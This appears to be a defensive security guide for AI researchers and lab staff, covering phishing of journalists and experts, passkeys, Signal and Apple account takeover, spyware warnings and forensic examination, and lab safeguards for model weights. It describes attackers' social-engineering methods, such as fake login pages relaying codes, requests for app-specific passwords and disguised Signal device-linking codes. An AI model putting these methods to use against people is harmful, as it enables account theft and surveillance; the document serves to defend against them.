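In April 2026 Access Now, the mobile security company Lookout and SMEX, a digital rights group in the Middle East, published linked investigations of that phishing. The targets were Eltantawy and the exiled Egyptian journalist Mostafa Al-A'sar in 2023 and 2024, and a prominent Lebanese journalist in 2025. Lookout's *Beyond BITTER* (2026) concludes with moderate confidence that unknown clients hired either BITTER, a hacking group with suspected ties to the Indian government, or a firm connected with it. The attackers probably steered Android users towards spyware disguised as a messaging app, while they sent iPhone users to fake iCloud pages. Lookout notes that this approach is common among attackers with no reliable way to infect an iPhone.

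The Lebanese journalist received an iMessage on 19 May 2025, supposedly from an Apple verification service, warning that a new device had joined their account. The link led to a fake Apple login page. According to SMEX's *Rotten Apple* (2026), the attackers used the stolen login to add a virtual device to the account, which gave them continuing access to data in Apple's cloud. The journalist noticed and ended the attackers' sessions. Two more phishing messages, sent through WhatsApp on 21 and 22 May, failed.

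SMEX tested the page that the later messages linked to. The page already contained the journalist's email address. It rejected a wrong password, so it was apparently checking each attempt with Apple. It then accepted the right password and, within another eighteen seconds, the login code. The whole test took half a minute. Login codes expire quickly, but an attacker who uses one at once can still get in.

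Al-A'sar also typed his Apple password into a fake page, but he stopped when a login prompt showed an attempt from Egypt, where he no longer lived. Lookout refers to a compromised Egyptian account, but Access Now, whose helpline handled the case, reports that the attackers got into neither man's accounts. The location in the prompt alerted him, but an attacker can avoid revealing a suspicious location by connecting through a computer near the victim.

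### How a passkey defeats the fake page

A passkey is a login credential that a phone, computer or password manager keeps for its owner. A hardware key is a small separate device that does the same job. Both tie the login to the website's address:

1. During setup, the device creates two matching keys for the site. It gives the site the public key and keeps the private key, along with a record of the site's address.
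2. At each login, the site sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser takes the address of the page that is asking and looks for a passkey made for that address.
4. The owner approves with a fingerprint, PIN or touch. The device then signs the challenge and the address with the private key.
5. The site uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the challenge and address are its own.

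Suppose the real site is login.example.com and the attacker's copy is at login-example.com. The copy can fetch a genuine challenge and pass it on, as the page SMEX tested did with passwords and codes. At step 3, however, the browser has no passkey for the copy's address, so it signs nothing. Even if faulty software did sign, the signature would contain the wrong address and the real site would reject it. This protects the owner even if they don't notice the hyphen. A six-digit code contains no address, so if the owner types it into the copy, the attacker can use it on the real site.

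An attacker can get around this protection if the account still accepts a password and a code, because the fake page can claim that passkeys aren't working and ask for those instead. Owners should remove these weaker methods wherever the service allows it. Apple lets people require hardware keys for new logins to their Apple account, and that setting would very probably have stopped the attack on the Lebanese journalist.

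### The password that Keir Giles made for his attackers

On 22 May 2025 Keir Giles, a British expert on the Russian military, received an invitation to a consultation from "Claudie S. Weber" of the US State Department. The sender used a Gmail address but copied in four state.gov addresses. *Same Sea, New Phish* (Scott-Railton, Brown and Marczak, 2025) found no evidence that she exists. The attackers had probably invented the four addresses too, knowing that the department's mail server apparently accepts messages to addresses that don't exist, so Giles would have seen no error message when he replied to all.

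He replied that the date might not suit him. "Weber" didn't press him, and suggested that he register on the department's guest platform for future meetings. An official-looking PDF gave instructions to open his Google account settings, create an app-specific password named "ms.state.gov", and send it to his contact.

An app-specific password is a 16-character code that lets old mail programs skip the second login step, which they can't handle. Its name is only a label, so anyone who has the code can read the mailbox. Giles created several, on more than one account, over more than ten exchanges with the attackers. When he had trouble, they asked for screenshots and helped him fix the problem.

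A passkey could not have prevented this, because Giles was on Google's real website. Roncone and Shields (2025) point out in *What's in an ASP?* that Google notifies the owner whenever someone creates an app password, but that alert is unlikely to alarm someone who has just created one on purpose. Google's Advanced Protection Program would have been a better defence, because it doesn't allow app passwords. Calling the State Department on a number Giles had found himself would probably also have exposed the invitation as fake.

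Google eventually detected the attack and locked the accounts. It attributes the campaign to UNC6293, a Russian state-backed group. Giles expects the attackers to release his emails with forgeries mixed in, and Scott-Railton and colleagues think this is likely. Attackers could harm an AI evaluator in the same way by publishing a genuine test report with a few numbers altered.

Scott-Railton told CyberScoop after the attack that "the days of just tricking someone to hand over a password are over." That is a fair description of attacks on people with stronger protection than codes, but accounts that still rely on codes can be lost to a fake login page, as the Lebanese journalist's was that same week. By August 2026 Google was tracking three groups linked to Russia that abuse genuine login features instead, and Bitdefender reports that UNC6293 has asked people to complete a real login and then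 hand over the resulting code or web address.

### What else gets past a passkey

| Way around | Why the passkey doesn't help | What does |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen session token | The owner has already logged in | Ending all sessions in the account settings |
| Weak recovery | The attacker persuades the service to let them in without the passkey | Removing old phone numbers and email addresses |
| App-specific password | It skips the second login step | A programme that blocks such passwords |
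| Malicious app | The owner gives it access on the genuine site | Reviewing connected apps; asking an administrator first |
| Malware on the device | It can use accounts the owner has opened | Updates and a hardened mode |

The malicious app is the least familiar of these. Many websites offer to connect to a Google or Microsoft account, and the owner then sees that company's real permission page. Access Now documented attackers using Google's page in the Egyptian cases. Changing the password afterwards may not remove the app's access, so the owner has to revoke it separately.

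### Signal accounts and the extra device

Signal encrypts messages end to end, but attackers have found several ways to read them by gaining access to a user's account. *Signals of Trouble* (Black, 2025) describes how groups aligned with Russia exploited linked devices, the feature that lets people use Signal on a laptop as well as a phone. To link a device, the account's owner scans a QR code. The attackers disguised their own codes as group invitations, security alerts or instructions from Signal, so anyone who scanned one linked the attackers' device to their account.

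The target saw what looked like an ordinary group invitation. In one version, the page was nearly identical to Signal's own, but its button linked the attacker's device to the target's account instead of opening the group. From then on, new messages reached both the target and the attacker. The phone contained no malware and the conversations looked the same, so the target might not notice for months. Checking the list of linked devices in Signal's settings takes a few seconds and would show the attacker's device.

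Attackers have also tried to take the whole account or its history:

| What the victim gives away | What the attacker gets | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a linked device | Copies of new messages | Checking linked devices regularly |
| The code sent by text message, and the PIN if Signal asks for it | The account, including the ability to write as the victim | Registration lock and a secret PIN |
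| The backup recovery key, together with control of the account | The messages and files in the backup | Never giving the key to anyone |

Registration lock requires the PIN before anyone can register the owner's number on another phone, so an attacker who gets the text message through the phone company still can't register the number. The lock doesn't prevent device linking, and it fails if the owner also reveals the PIN, which is why the attackers asked for that too.

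IT Magazine's *Signal kündigt Massnahmen gegen weitreichenden Phishing-Angriff an* describes a trick used mainly on German politicians. The attackers posed as Signal support, took over victims' accounts and changed the phone numbers. They told victims that signing up again was part of the normal process. Some did so and apparently never realised they had lost their old accounts.

By January 2026, attackers in this campaign had messaged almost 14,000 Signal accounts (Reuter, 2026, *Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen*). In March, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that hackers linked to Russia had compromised thousands of messaging accounts (DomainTools, *Threat Intelligence Report*). These figures don't give a success rate, because the American warning wasn't limited to this campaign.

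Signal responded to phishing in May by adding a "Name not verified" label and a second confirmation before users accept a message from a stranger, according to Help Net Security's *Signal responds to phishing attacks with new in-app security warnings* (2026). Two weeks later, attackers calling themselves "Signal Support" were asking activists for their backup recovery keys, with the new label visible under the name. Signal hasn't published figures on how many people the changes have protected.

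### Encrypted backups

Those recovery keys belong to Secure Backups, an optional feature that Signal introduced in September 2025. The phone encrypts the message history before uploading it, and decrypting it requires a 64-character key that Signal never receives. Tech Times' *Signal Phishing Attack Steals Backup Keys, Exposing Full Encrypted Chat History* (2026) explains that an attacker needs both this key and control of the account. This method can give attackers years of old messages, whereas earlier phishing gave them new ones.

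The first known targets were critics of the Chinese Communist Party, but Access Now heard from two people outside that group. *FBI warns of Russian Intelligence phishing campaign abusing Signal support services* (Collins, 2026) reports the FBI's June warning that Russian intelligence was also after recovery keys. Several groups may well be using the same trick.

Apple's equivalent is Advanced Data Protection. By default, Apple holds keys to iCloud backups, which lets it help customers who forget their passwords. With the setting on, only the owner's trusted devices hold those keys, so an intruder who has phished the Apple password and a login code should also need a device passcode or recovery method to read the backup. iCloud mail, contacts and calendars don't get this protection, so an attacker could still learn whom the owner is meeting and when.

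Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in the United Kingdom in February 2025, after the British government demanded access to encrypted data. Researchers there who can't turn it on can switch off iCloud backup and make encrypted backups to a computer instead.

Encrypting one person's backup protects only that copy. If an alignment researcher discusses an unpublished result with four colleagues, each colleague's backup may also contain the conversation. Any group that discusses sensitive work should agree to encrypt its backups or turn them off.

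### Google's Advanced Protection Program

Google's Advanced Protection Program is free and intended for people at high risk of targeted attacks. It requires a passkey or hardware key for new logins, limits which outside apps can access the owner's data, and adds checks to account recovery. The program protects a Google account, while Android's similarly named Advanced Protection hardens a phone. Someone with a Google account and an Android phone should turn on both.

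Scott-Railton and colleagues believe that enrolling in the programme would help block attacks like the one on Giles. Roncone and Shields confirm that an enrolled account can't create app passwords, but they give no figures comparing how often enrolled and unenrolled accounts are taken over. The argument for enrolling therefore rests on how the programme works, which is reason enough because it is free. The main inconvenience is that some older mail programs and third-party apps stop working.

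People in Google's programme can still have accounts taken over. After Google exposed UNC6293's first campaign, the group contacted some of the same people again under new names. It also tried to get others to link an attacker's device to their Microsoft accounts, which Google's programme doesn't protect.

### What this means for people in AI

Most of this applies to lab staff with little change, because the attacks depend on ordinary services rather than the victim's profession. The main difference is that a lab can enforce strong logins on its own accounts, though it has much less control over an employee's personal Gmail, Signal or Apple account. Those accounts also receive work material, such as questions from outside collaborators and drafts that employees want to read while travelling.

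Group chats are especially vulnerable because an attacker who links a device to one member's account receives everything the group writes from then on. Unpublished evaluation results and working jailbreaks don't belong in a large group chat, even if the app's encryption is good.

Conference and recruitment lures suit AI research unusually well. The fake addresses Lookout found imitated Columbia University, Temple University, video calls and job applications. Google's August 2026 findings list academics and think-tank analysts among the targets, and the headline of Paganini (2026) is *Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp*. TA419 used a similar lure, an invitation to a fake AI policy committee.

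People in the field get genuine invitations from strangers all the time, so judging what a stranger asks for is more practical than ignoring strangers altogether. An organiser may need a name, an email address and perhaps a passport number for a visa, but never an app password, a login code or permission to read a mailbox. Joining a discussion group should never require linking a device.

Attacks that use job offers are harder to defend against because the target has a reason to keep quiet. Al-A'sar got his suspicious link from someone he had been talking to about a position. An engineer who is thinking of leaving a lab will probably discuss jobs from a personal account and won't want to show a suspicious message to the lab's security team. Labs could help by paying for an outside adviser who doesn't report back to them.

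### Recovery through a relative or a phone company

Account recovery is often less secure than normal login. Suppose an engineer protects her Google account with a hardware key, but her recovery address is an old university mailbox. The university resets passwords by text message, and her phone number is still on her father's family plan. An attacker who persuades the phone company to move her number to another SIM card can reset the mailbox password, then use the mailbox to try to recover the Google account. Google may refuse or delay the request, but the attacker doesn't need the hardware key to make it.

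In this example the father is also a target, because as the account holder he may be able to approve changes to her number. An attacker could take over the number by deceiving him in a phone call. If he lives in an authoritarian state, the government may be able to get her text messages from the carrier without asking him.

The remedy is to list every phone number and email address that can reset an important account, do the same for each of those email addresses, and remove recovery options until none depends on a text message. A second hardware key kept in a safe place makes most of these options unnecessary. If a phone number is mandatory, it should be on a contract in the engineer's own name, with a PIN that the carrier requires before transferring the number.

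AboutSignal's *Signal registration without a phone number now available in Android beta* (2026) reports that people testing the app can now create an account without a phone number, so registration doesn't depend on a phone company. Apple lets people choose a trusted relative or friend to help them recover their account. This contact can't open the account alone, but for someone with family under an authoritarian government, a friend who lives elsewhere is a safer choice than a relative there.

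## How is an infection found, and what should follow a warning?

Someone can take every precaution described so far and still get spyware on their phone, usually without noticing. Ordinary users have no reliable way to check, as John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab told a Serbian news site (European Western Balkans, *Surveillance scandal in Serbia*, 2026). Infections mostly come to light when a company such as Apple warns the owner, a specialist examines the phone, or a security firm that monitors many phones notices something odd on one.

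### What a threat notification means

Apple has sent threat notifications since 2021. They arrive by email and appear at the top of the owner's Apple account page and, since September 2026, on the phone's lock screen and in its settings, according to Access Now. Apple calls them high-confidence alerts but accepts that its investigations can never be certain. It doesn't reveal what triggers a warning, because attackers could use that information to avoid detection. The outside groups that help recipients don't know either.

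The recipient therefore learns that somebody probably attacked the phone, but not who did it, which spyware they used or whether it worked. An attempt can fail. In February 2025 a Serbian investigative journalist received a Viber message with a link that would have led to Pegasus. She didn't click it, and Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) reports that an examination of her phone showed no sign of infection.

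A fake warning would work well for phishing, as the message the Lebanese journalist received from "Apple" showed. To check a warning, the owner should type account.apple.com into a browser, preferably on another device, and sign in. A genuine warning will appear at the top of the page. Apple's warnings never ask anyone to click a link, install something or provide a password or code.

Receiving no warning is much less informative than receiving one. Apple can warn people only about attacks it has detected, and it may detect them late. According to Access Now's *Digital Security Helpline and Apple threat notifications*, warnings often concern attempts made some months earlier.

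### Serbia in 2026

On 13 August 2026, Apple notified users in 110 countries, according to Vicens of Reuters. Apple did not say how many users it notified. In Serbia, some of the students who had been leading protests against corruption took their phones to the SHARE Foundation.

The Citizen Lab described at least 14 people there as having received Apple's warnings. SHARE Foundation's *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* (2026) also arrives at 14, but only 12 of them had come with a warning:

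| People | What had happened | What SHARE and its partners concluded |
|---|---|---|
| One student activist | Apple sent a warning | Pegasus infected the phone |
| Eleven others | Apple sent a warning | Presumed infected |
| One student | Police had taken the phone during questioning | A new version of NoviSpy was on the phone |
| One more person | A television channel had broadcast private Viber messages from the phone | The same spyware was on the phone |

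NoviSpy, which someone has to install by hand, runs on Android, so Apple's warnings couldn't have helped its two victims. Anyone whose phone the police have held, or whose private messages have appeared in public, has good reason to have their phone examined without waiting for a notification.

Calling all eleven phones "presumed infected" is a precaution and doesn't mean that spyware got onto every one. The precaution is sensible because treating a clean phone as infected causes a few days of trouble, while treating an infected phone as clean could leave an intruder with access for months.

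The confirmed infection also shows how late a warning can come. The Citizen Lab found traces of Pegasus from December 2025 and January 2026, and Apple's notification came more than six months after the last of them. Serbia held local elections in the meantime, on 29 March. The Citizen Lab did not rule out further infections, so Apple may have been reacting to a later attack on the same phone. For an AI evaluator, a six-month delay could easily cover the whole period between testing a model and its release.

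Two more cases followed in October, those of the Belgrade rector, Vladan Djokic, and the former prosecutor Rade Bajic. Bajic had received a warning on 13 August, but Reuters' *Two Serbian opposition figures targeted with spyware, research group says* reports that neither he nor the Citizen Lab could establish with certainty whether anyone had hacked his phone. The Insider's *Телефон ректора Белградского университета, одного из лидеров протестов в Сербии, взломали* (2026) reports that Apple sent him a reminder two weeks after the first warning, and that there are at least 16 known Serbian targets.

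### What an examiner looks for

Examiners rarely find the implant itself, because most phone implants run only in temporary memory. Instead, they look for side effects, such as a process that shouldn't exist, a suspiciously timed crash, or a connection to a server that a spyware customer is known to use. In the Serbian student's case, according to European Western Balkans, the researchers checked logs and leftover files for general signs of a break-in and for signs of known spyware families. They have collected such signs for Pegasus since 2016.

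The best-known free tool for this work is the Mobile Verification Toolkit (MVT), which Amnesty International develops. It reads an iPhone backup or data extracted from an Android phone, puts the records into a single timeline, and compares them with a list of indicators, such as web addresses and process names that researchers have linked to spyware. The toolkit's *Introduction* warns that the public lists can't show that a phone is clean on their own. Researchers keep their newest indicators private, presumably so that vendors can't remove those traces from the next version of their spyware. An engineer who runs MVT with only the public lists and finds nothing has ruled out only some older or carelessly run spyware.

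Apple's diagnostic files can contain evidence that a backup lacks. One of them, the shutdown log, lists processes that delayed the phone's shutdown, and older versions of Pegasus and Predator appeared there. iVerify found that iOS 26, released in September 2025, overwrote this log at every restart instead of adding to it, so anyone who updated and restarted lost the older entries. Apple reversed the change in iOS 26.2, according to Frielingsdorf (2026), iVerify's head of research. He adds that newer versions of both products no longer leave these traces, so the loss mainly affects people investigating attacks before 2023.

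Android phones used to be harder to examine because their system log has a fixed size, and new entries soon replace old ones. To address this, Google launched Intrusion Logging in May 2026 as an optional part of Android's Advanced Protection. The phone records security events and network connections, encrypts them with a key only the owner has, and by default uploads them to the owner's Google account once a day.

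Amnesty International's *Android Intrusion Logging as a new source of data* (2026) uses the example of a phone that officials seize and later return. Suppose a border officer takes a researcher's phone for forty minutes. The log might contain these invented entries:

| Time | Entry | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Screen locked | The owner hands over the phone |
| 14:15 | Successful unlock | Somebody got past the lock |
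| 14:18 | Command from a connected computer | Somebody is working on the phone through its USB port |
| 14:21 | App installed | Possible spyware |
| 14:24 | The app contacts an unknown server | The app may be sending data |
| 03:10, next day | App removed | Somebody may be hiding the evidence |

Without the log, an examiner might see only a normal phone by the following morning.

Intrusion Logging can't recover anything from before the owner turned it on. Amnesty International says it is available only on Google's Pixel phones so far, while The Hacker News (2026) reports that it is rolling out to all devices with Android 16's December update or later. Owners of other phones can check whether theirs have the setting. An attacker with full control of a phone might also tamper with entries before the daily upload.

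Access Now points out that good investigators rarely guarantee that a phone is safe. The evidence may have expired, the spyware may be new, or its operators may have deleted the traces.

How much a clean result means depends heavily on why the phone was examined. Suppose that half of the phones whose owners receive a warning are infected, and that an examination finds 80% of infections and wrongly flags 1% of clean phones. Out of 100 such phones, the examination misses 10 infected ones and correctly clears about 50, so a phone with a clean result still has a 17% chance of being infected. If months of delay have destroyed so much evidence that the examination finds only 30% of infections, that chance rises to 41%. These inputs are assumptions, but the calculation helps explain why the Citizen Lab wants people who receive a warning to treat their phones as infected even before an examination.

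### What monitoring many phones can add

Commercial services install an app on each of a company's phones and compare the results. A crash that would seem unremarkable on one phone may stand out if it appears on only four out of 50,000, which is how iVerify came to suspect the iMessage flaw it called NICKNAME. These services also let a lab check its staff's phones every week, whereas a specialist might need days for each one.

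Spyware detection apps run inside a sandbox like any other app, so they can't inspect the whole phone. Access Now says the leading spyware vendors test their products against popular detection tools before selling them. A clean result means only that the app found no match with the indicators its maker knows about. These apps may still catch cheap spyware and remind people to install updates.

False alarms are a further problem. Suppose a lab tests 2,000 staff phones, two of which are infected, and the test catches 80% of infections but wrongly flags 1% of clean phones. On average, it would flag 1.6 of the infected phones and about 20 of the 1,998 clean ones. A flagged phone would therefore have only a 1.6 in 21.6 chance of being infected, or about 7%.

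| What changes | Infected phones flagged | False alarms | Chance that a flagged phone is infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the example above) | 1.6 | 20 | 7% |
| The test catches every infection | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| Ten phones are infected instead of two | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| The test wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean phones | 1.6 | 2 | 44% |
| Flagged phones must also fail a second, independent test | 1.3 | 0.2 | 86% |
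| The lab tests only 20 people with a threat notification, half of them infected | 8 | 0.1 | 99% |

Catching more infections barely improves the figure, because nearly all the flagged phones are false alarms. Reducing false alarms improves it a great deal. A second test does this well if it makes different mistakes, but two products that rely on the same list of indicators could both flag the same harmless file. The last row shows the same imperfect test used on people who already have a strong reason for concern.

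Mass screening in this example is still useful if the lab can properly examine the 22 phones flagged out of 2,000. But a manager who reads "flagged" as "infected" will be wrong more than nine times out of ten, and an employee could suffer for it. If the lab repeats the test every month and the false alarms fall on different people each time, about 240 staff members a year will be frightened unnecessarily and may then ignore a real alert.

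### What to do, in order

The steps below assume a genuine warning. Someone with a doubtful result from a monitoring app can begin with the first and third.

The first step is to preserve the evidence, so the owner should not wipe the phone. A factory reset deletes the logs and leftover files that an examiner needs. Without them, nobody may learn when the intrusion began or which colleagues were also at risk, and Apple may lose a chance to find and fix the flaw. Access Now also cautions that a reset won't necessarily prevent a new infection.

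Published advice differs on what to do after a warning. Access Now's instructions for people with an Apple warning begin with updating the phone and list a backup as the third step. CERT-FR recommends handling the phone as little as possible and contacting its experts. In a more recent explainer, Access Now adds that a phone overwrites data every minute it stays on, so waiting can also destroy evidence. Since the move to iOS 26 destroyed evidence on some phones, the safest sequence is to contact an expert from another device at once, then save a backup and the diagnostic files, and only then update. If no expert answers within a day, the owner should make the backup anyway. The phone should stay out of rooms where people talk about work.

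**2. The owner moves to a clean device.** A different phone, fully updated and in a hardened mode, lets the owner keep working. It should be a device the attacker is unlikely to have reached, which may rule out an old tablet that shares the same Apple account. The attacker may still know the owner's number and could try again.

**3. An expert should examine the phone.** This can take weeks, so the remaining steps shouldn't wait for the result. A careful examiner may ask another laboratory to check the findings. In Serbia, the Citizen Lab and Amnesty International independently confirmed what SHARE had found.

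**4. End sessions and replace credentials.** The owner should do this from the clean device, because an implant on the old phone could read each new password as they type it. They should end all sessions first, since a stolen session token may keep working after a password change. They should then replace passwords and app-specific passwords, and check connected apps and linked devices. The employer's administrators can end sessions for work accounts within minutes.

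**5. Working out what was exposed.** The owner and the employer need a list of what the phone stored or its microphone could have picked up, from the earliest plausible date of infection until the owner stopped carrying it. The infection may have begun before the earliest trace found, because older traces may have disappeared.

Suppose an outside evaluator receives a warning in August, and the examiner finds traces of spyware from January. Her calendar and files show that in January she had test results for a model that was then unreleased, a working jailbreak, and a list of five unpatched software flaws. The developer has since released the model and published the results, so little about them remains to protect. The most urgent risks are to other people. The jailbreak still works, so she should call the developer the same day. Three of the flaws now have fixes, and she should tell the makers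 of the other two programs that an attacker may already know about the flaws in them.

**6. Warning contacts.** The Citizen Lab recommends that recipients' family members and collaborators also seek screening. Scott-Railton compares warnings to ants in a kitchen, where seeing one means many more are hiding. The recipient should write to contacts from the clean device and say roughly which months are affected, so that colleagues can check what they sent.

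Access Now strongly recommends asking a lawyer whether it is safe to report an attack to the authorities before doing so. An engineer in San Francisco who suspects a foreign state has little to fear from calling the FBI, but an academic who criticises her own government could be reporting the crime to the people who committed it. Her phone may not show who was responsible, because the best evidence of who ordered an attack is on the spyware customer's premises. According to NSO, Pegasus keeps a log of every use there.

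### Who will examine the phone?

Apple refers the people it warns to Access Now's *Digital Security Helpline*, which is free and promises a first reply within two hours. But the helpline serves only civil society, so a lab engineer who follows Apple's advice will probably have to find help elsewhere.

People outside the labs have a better chance of getting help. Access Now's *Helpline Mandate* lists individual researchers and civil society organisations among those it serves, which could include an academic or a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The helpline vets every new request and may turn down people affiliated with current holders of political office or with "military arms". An academic who advises a minister, or a nonprofit that tests models for a defence ministry, might therefore be refused. The page for people with Apple warnings also gives a narrower list of examples, which leaves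 out researchers. Anyone unsure whether they qualify can ask the helpline, ideally before they need help.

Amnesty International's Security Lab also serves only civil society. It temporarily can't accept requests from the public because it lacks capacity, according to a notice dated 2 April 2025 on Amnesty's *At risk? get HELP*. It also works through six partner organisations, including Access Now, Human Rights Watch and Reporters sans Frontières, according to Amnesty's *Digital Forensic Support*. The Citizen Lab refers people outside Serbia to experts such as Access Now's helpline. It did examine the phone of Djokic, the academic in the Belgrade case, who was a prominent supporter of the protests. An evaluator with a routine research job may look less urgent.

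Lab staff have to rely on their employer, a commercial forensic firm or the state. In France, CERT-FR invites anyone who receives a threat notification to contact it. Staff at small AI companies are the most likely to be left without help, because these companies have no security team and aren't part of civil society. A lab that gives such a company access to an unreleased model could reasonably also pay for the company's forensic help.

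Confidentiality agreements make it harder for evaluators to have a device examined. Under Access Now's *Helpline Terms of Service*, the helpline may ask for access to a device and its contents, including other people's information. If the phone contains a lab's unpublished results, handing over a backup could breach the evaluator's contract with the lab. The contract should therefore include, before any warning arrives, a clause allowing disclosure to a forensic examiner.

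### What does an employee give up by handing over a personal phone?

An examiner needs far more than a list of apps. MVT can extract call histories, text messages and WhatsApp messages, because the attack may have arrived in a message. Android's intrusion logs can include browsing history. The examiner may also learn about a pregnancy, a job application to a competitor or a colleague's complaint about a manager. The employee can agree to expose their own secrets, but the examiner may also read messages from friends and relatives who haven't agreed.

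MVT's licence prohibits using it on the phone of someone who doesn't consent. This rule is useful, but an employee who expects to be fired for refusing has little real choice. A bad internal investigation can also lead to an innocent person losing their job, as happened at Trenchant.

The lab has a legitimate interest too, because the phone may have exposed its research, or information that could endanger the public. But even without the phone, the lab can end the employee's sessions, replace their credentials and search its own servers' records for logins from unfamiliar computers. From the phone, it mainly needs to know whether there was an infection, when it happened and which work material was at risk.

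An outside examiner can answer those questions without giving the employer the messages. The lab would pay, but a written agreement would forbid the examiner to pass on anything else and set a date for deleting the copy of the phone's data. It would also bar the lab from using the results in a disciplinary case, except for serious crimes the parties name in advance. This costs more than using the lab's own staff, and an employee may still distrust a firm that depends on the lab for business. Letting the employee choose from several approved firms would help. Separate phones for work and private life would avoid much of the dispute, since few people would object to an employer examining a phone it owns.

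The conflict is worst for a whistleblower. A safety researcher might tell a regulator that her lab concealed a dangerous test result, then receive a warning from Apple. If she gives the phone to the lab, it may discover that she spoke to the regulator. If she tells nobody, an intruder may keep reading her work messages and her exchanges with the regulator. The regulator therefore also needs to know about the warning.

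She can report the warning without handing over the phone. The lab can then close her work sessions while her own lawyer arranges an independent examination, and she can alert the regulator from a clean device. The lawyer should read the examiner's terms first. At Access Now's helpline, for example, the people it helps need its written consent to mention that help publicly, even in legal filings. If she might need the forensic findings in court, she should get that consent at the start.

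## What can a lab do on the assumption that some phones are compromised?

Examinations find some infections late and miss others, so a lab has to plan for compromised phones it doesn't know about. Suppose each employee's phone has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. If 200 people know a training recipe, the chance that at least one of their phones is compromised that year is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, compared with about 10% if 20 people know it.

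The 0.5% is an assumption, but the comparison shows why limiting who knows what reduces risk even when no phone becomes safer. The lab should still expect about one compromised phone a year among the same 200 employees, but nine times out of ten that phone will now belong to someone who doesn't have the recipe.

### When a smaller group helps less

An exploit chain that works on one phone usually works on others with the same software, so infections tend to come in clusters. An attacker may also find out who the 20 people are and concentrate on them. Either possibility makes a smaller group less of an advantage:

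| What the attacker can do | 200 people know the recipe | 20 people know it |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise each phone with a 0.5% chance, independently | 63% | 10% |
| Nothing in nine years out of ten; in the tenth, compromise each phone with a 5% chance | 10% | 6% |
| Divide a fixed effort among those who know (0.5% each for 200 people, 5% each for 20) | 63% | 64% |

In the second row, the average risk to each phone is still 0.5% a year, but the bad year would expose about ten of the 200 phones at once. In the last row, the smaller group brings no benefit. That case is extreme, because trying the same exploit ten times on one phone doesn't make it ten times as likely to work, but it is still a good reason to keep secret who knows the recipe.

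If two of the 20 discuss the recipe in an open-plan office, the calculation should also include the phones of everyone within earshot.

A lab can also divide its secrets. Suppose it has ten training methods and tells each one to a different team of 20. If phones are compromised independently, the chance of losing at least one method is still 63%, but one compromised phone exposes one method instead of ten. If five executives know all ten methods, there is about a 2.5% chance that one of their phones exposes everything. That is far higher than the chance that an intruder gets into all ten teams separately, so the people who can read everything, including any assistants who read the executives' mail, need the most protection.

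### Keeping a phone from leading to the weights

RAND pairs its five classes of attacker with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, and SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The following measures interrupt the path from a phone to the weights:

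| Measure | Level | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys for sensitive actions | SL2 | Entering the account with a stolen password or session token |
| Access only from devices the lab manages | SL3 | Entering the account from the intruder's own computer |
| Few copies of the weights, all on servers | SL2 and SL3 | Finding a forgotten copy with weak protection |
| An interface that runs the model but doesn't release the file | SL3 | Reading the weights with an ordinary user's login |
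| Approval by more than one person | SL3 | Reading the weights with one stolen login |
| Encrypted computation | SL4 | Reading the weights on a server the intruder controls |
| Hardware limits on outgoing data | SL4 | Copying the file out quickly |

The level for managed devices comes from RAND's later study of insights, and the others come from its study of weights.

At SL2, RAND recommends that staff use a hardware key for every action that touches the weights or their defences, or at least for any such action more than about 60 seconds after the last check. A session token copied from a phone is then nearly useless for reaching the weights, though an attacker may still be able to use it to read the owner's email.

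Managed devices matter because the lab can require updates. The LastPass breach began with a known flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

Requiring two approvals helps a great deal if the approvers are independent. If 20 engineers are authorised and each phone has a 0.5% chance of being compromised each year, an intruder has about a 10% chance of compromising at least one in a year and only about a 0.4% chance of compromising two. But the second approver has to check each request properly, because one compromised account may be enough if engineers approve dozens of requests a day without reading them.

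Confidential computing keeps a model's weights encrypted in a server's memory and decrypts them only inside a protected part of the processor. An intruder who controls the server's operating system should therefore be unable to read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as a next step, but it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

The experts disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others expected them to fail and to hinder legitimate work. Both views seem reasonable, because a limit has to leave room for legitimate traffic. Suppose a conversation with a model needs 200 bytes of text a second. A thousand simultaneous conversations then need 1.6 megabits a second, and at that speed a 1-terabyte weight file would take 58 days to copy. A million conversations need 1.6 gigabits a second,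 enough to copy the file in under an hour and a half. A limit is therefore most useful on an internal research system. For a popular product, the lab could limit each server separately, so that an intruder would need to control hundreds of servers to copy the file that fast.

Experts similarly disagreed over how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. An interface that doesn't release the weights file makes the choice easier because fewer people then need direct access.

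At SL5, the lab would keep the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers. It would also have eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Dividing up what people know

Researchers have to discuss their insights, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the central defence for those insights. A compartment is a defined body of information and the people and systems allowed to access it.

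They return to Dr Chen, whose question about a training recipe led a colleague to share all of it. The higher levels handle her request differently:

- At SL2, her manager asks the team that owns the recipe, and the team's leader sends her a summary. This relies on good judgement and has no technical enforcement.
- At SL3, the recipe belongs to a compartment with the codeword ALPINE. An ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the actual techniques and sends it through a monitored channel.
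- At SL4, two people in ALPINE must approve the transfer. ALPINE has its own encryption keys, and Chen's copy carries a marker that identifies her as the recipient.
- At SL5, Chen doesn't even know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through an administrative office, and staff hand over the summary on a removable drive under a two-person rule.

From SL2 upwards, spyware on Chen's phone could collect only the summary, so the cheapest step provides much of the benefit against this threat. The stricter levels matter more when someone ignores the rules or an intruder gets into the servers. No level stops spyware on an ALPINE researcher's own phone from collecting whatever that person reads or says near it.

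If the summary appears at a competitor, the marker on Chen's copy shows that hers leaked, but an intruder may have taken it from her phone without her knowledge. A lab that dismissed her on that evidence could punish an innocent person, as Trenchant did.

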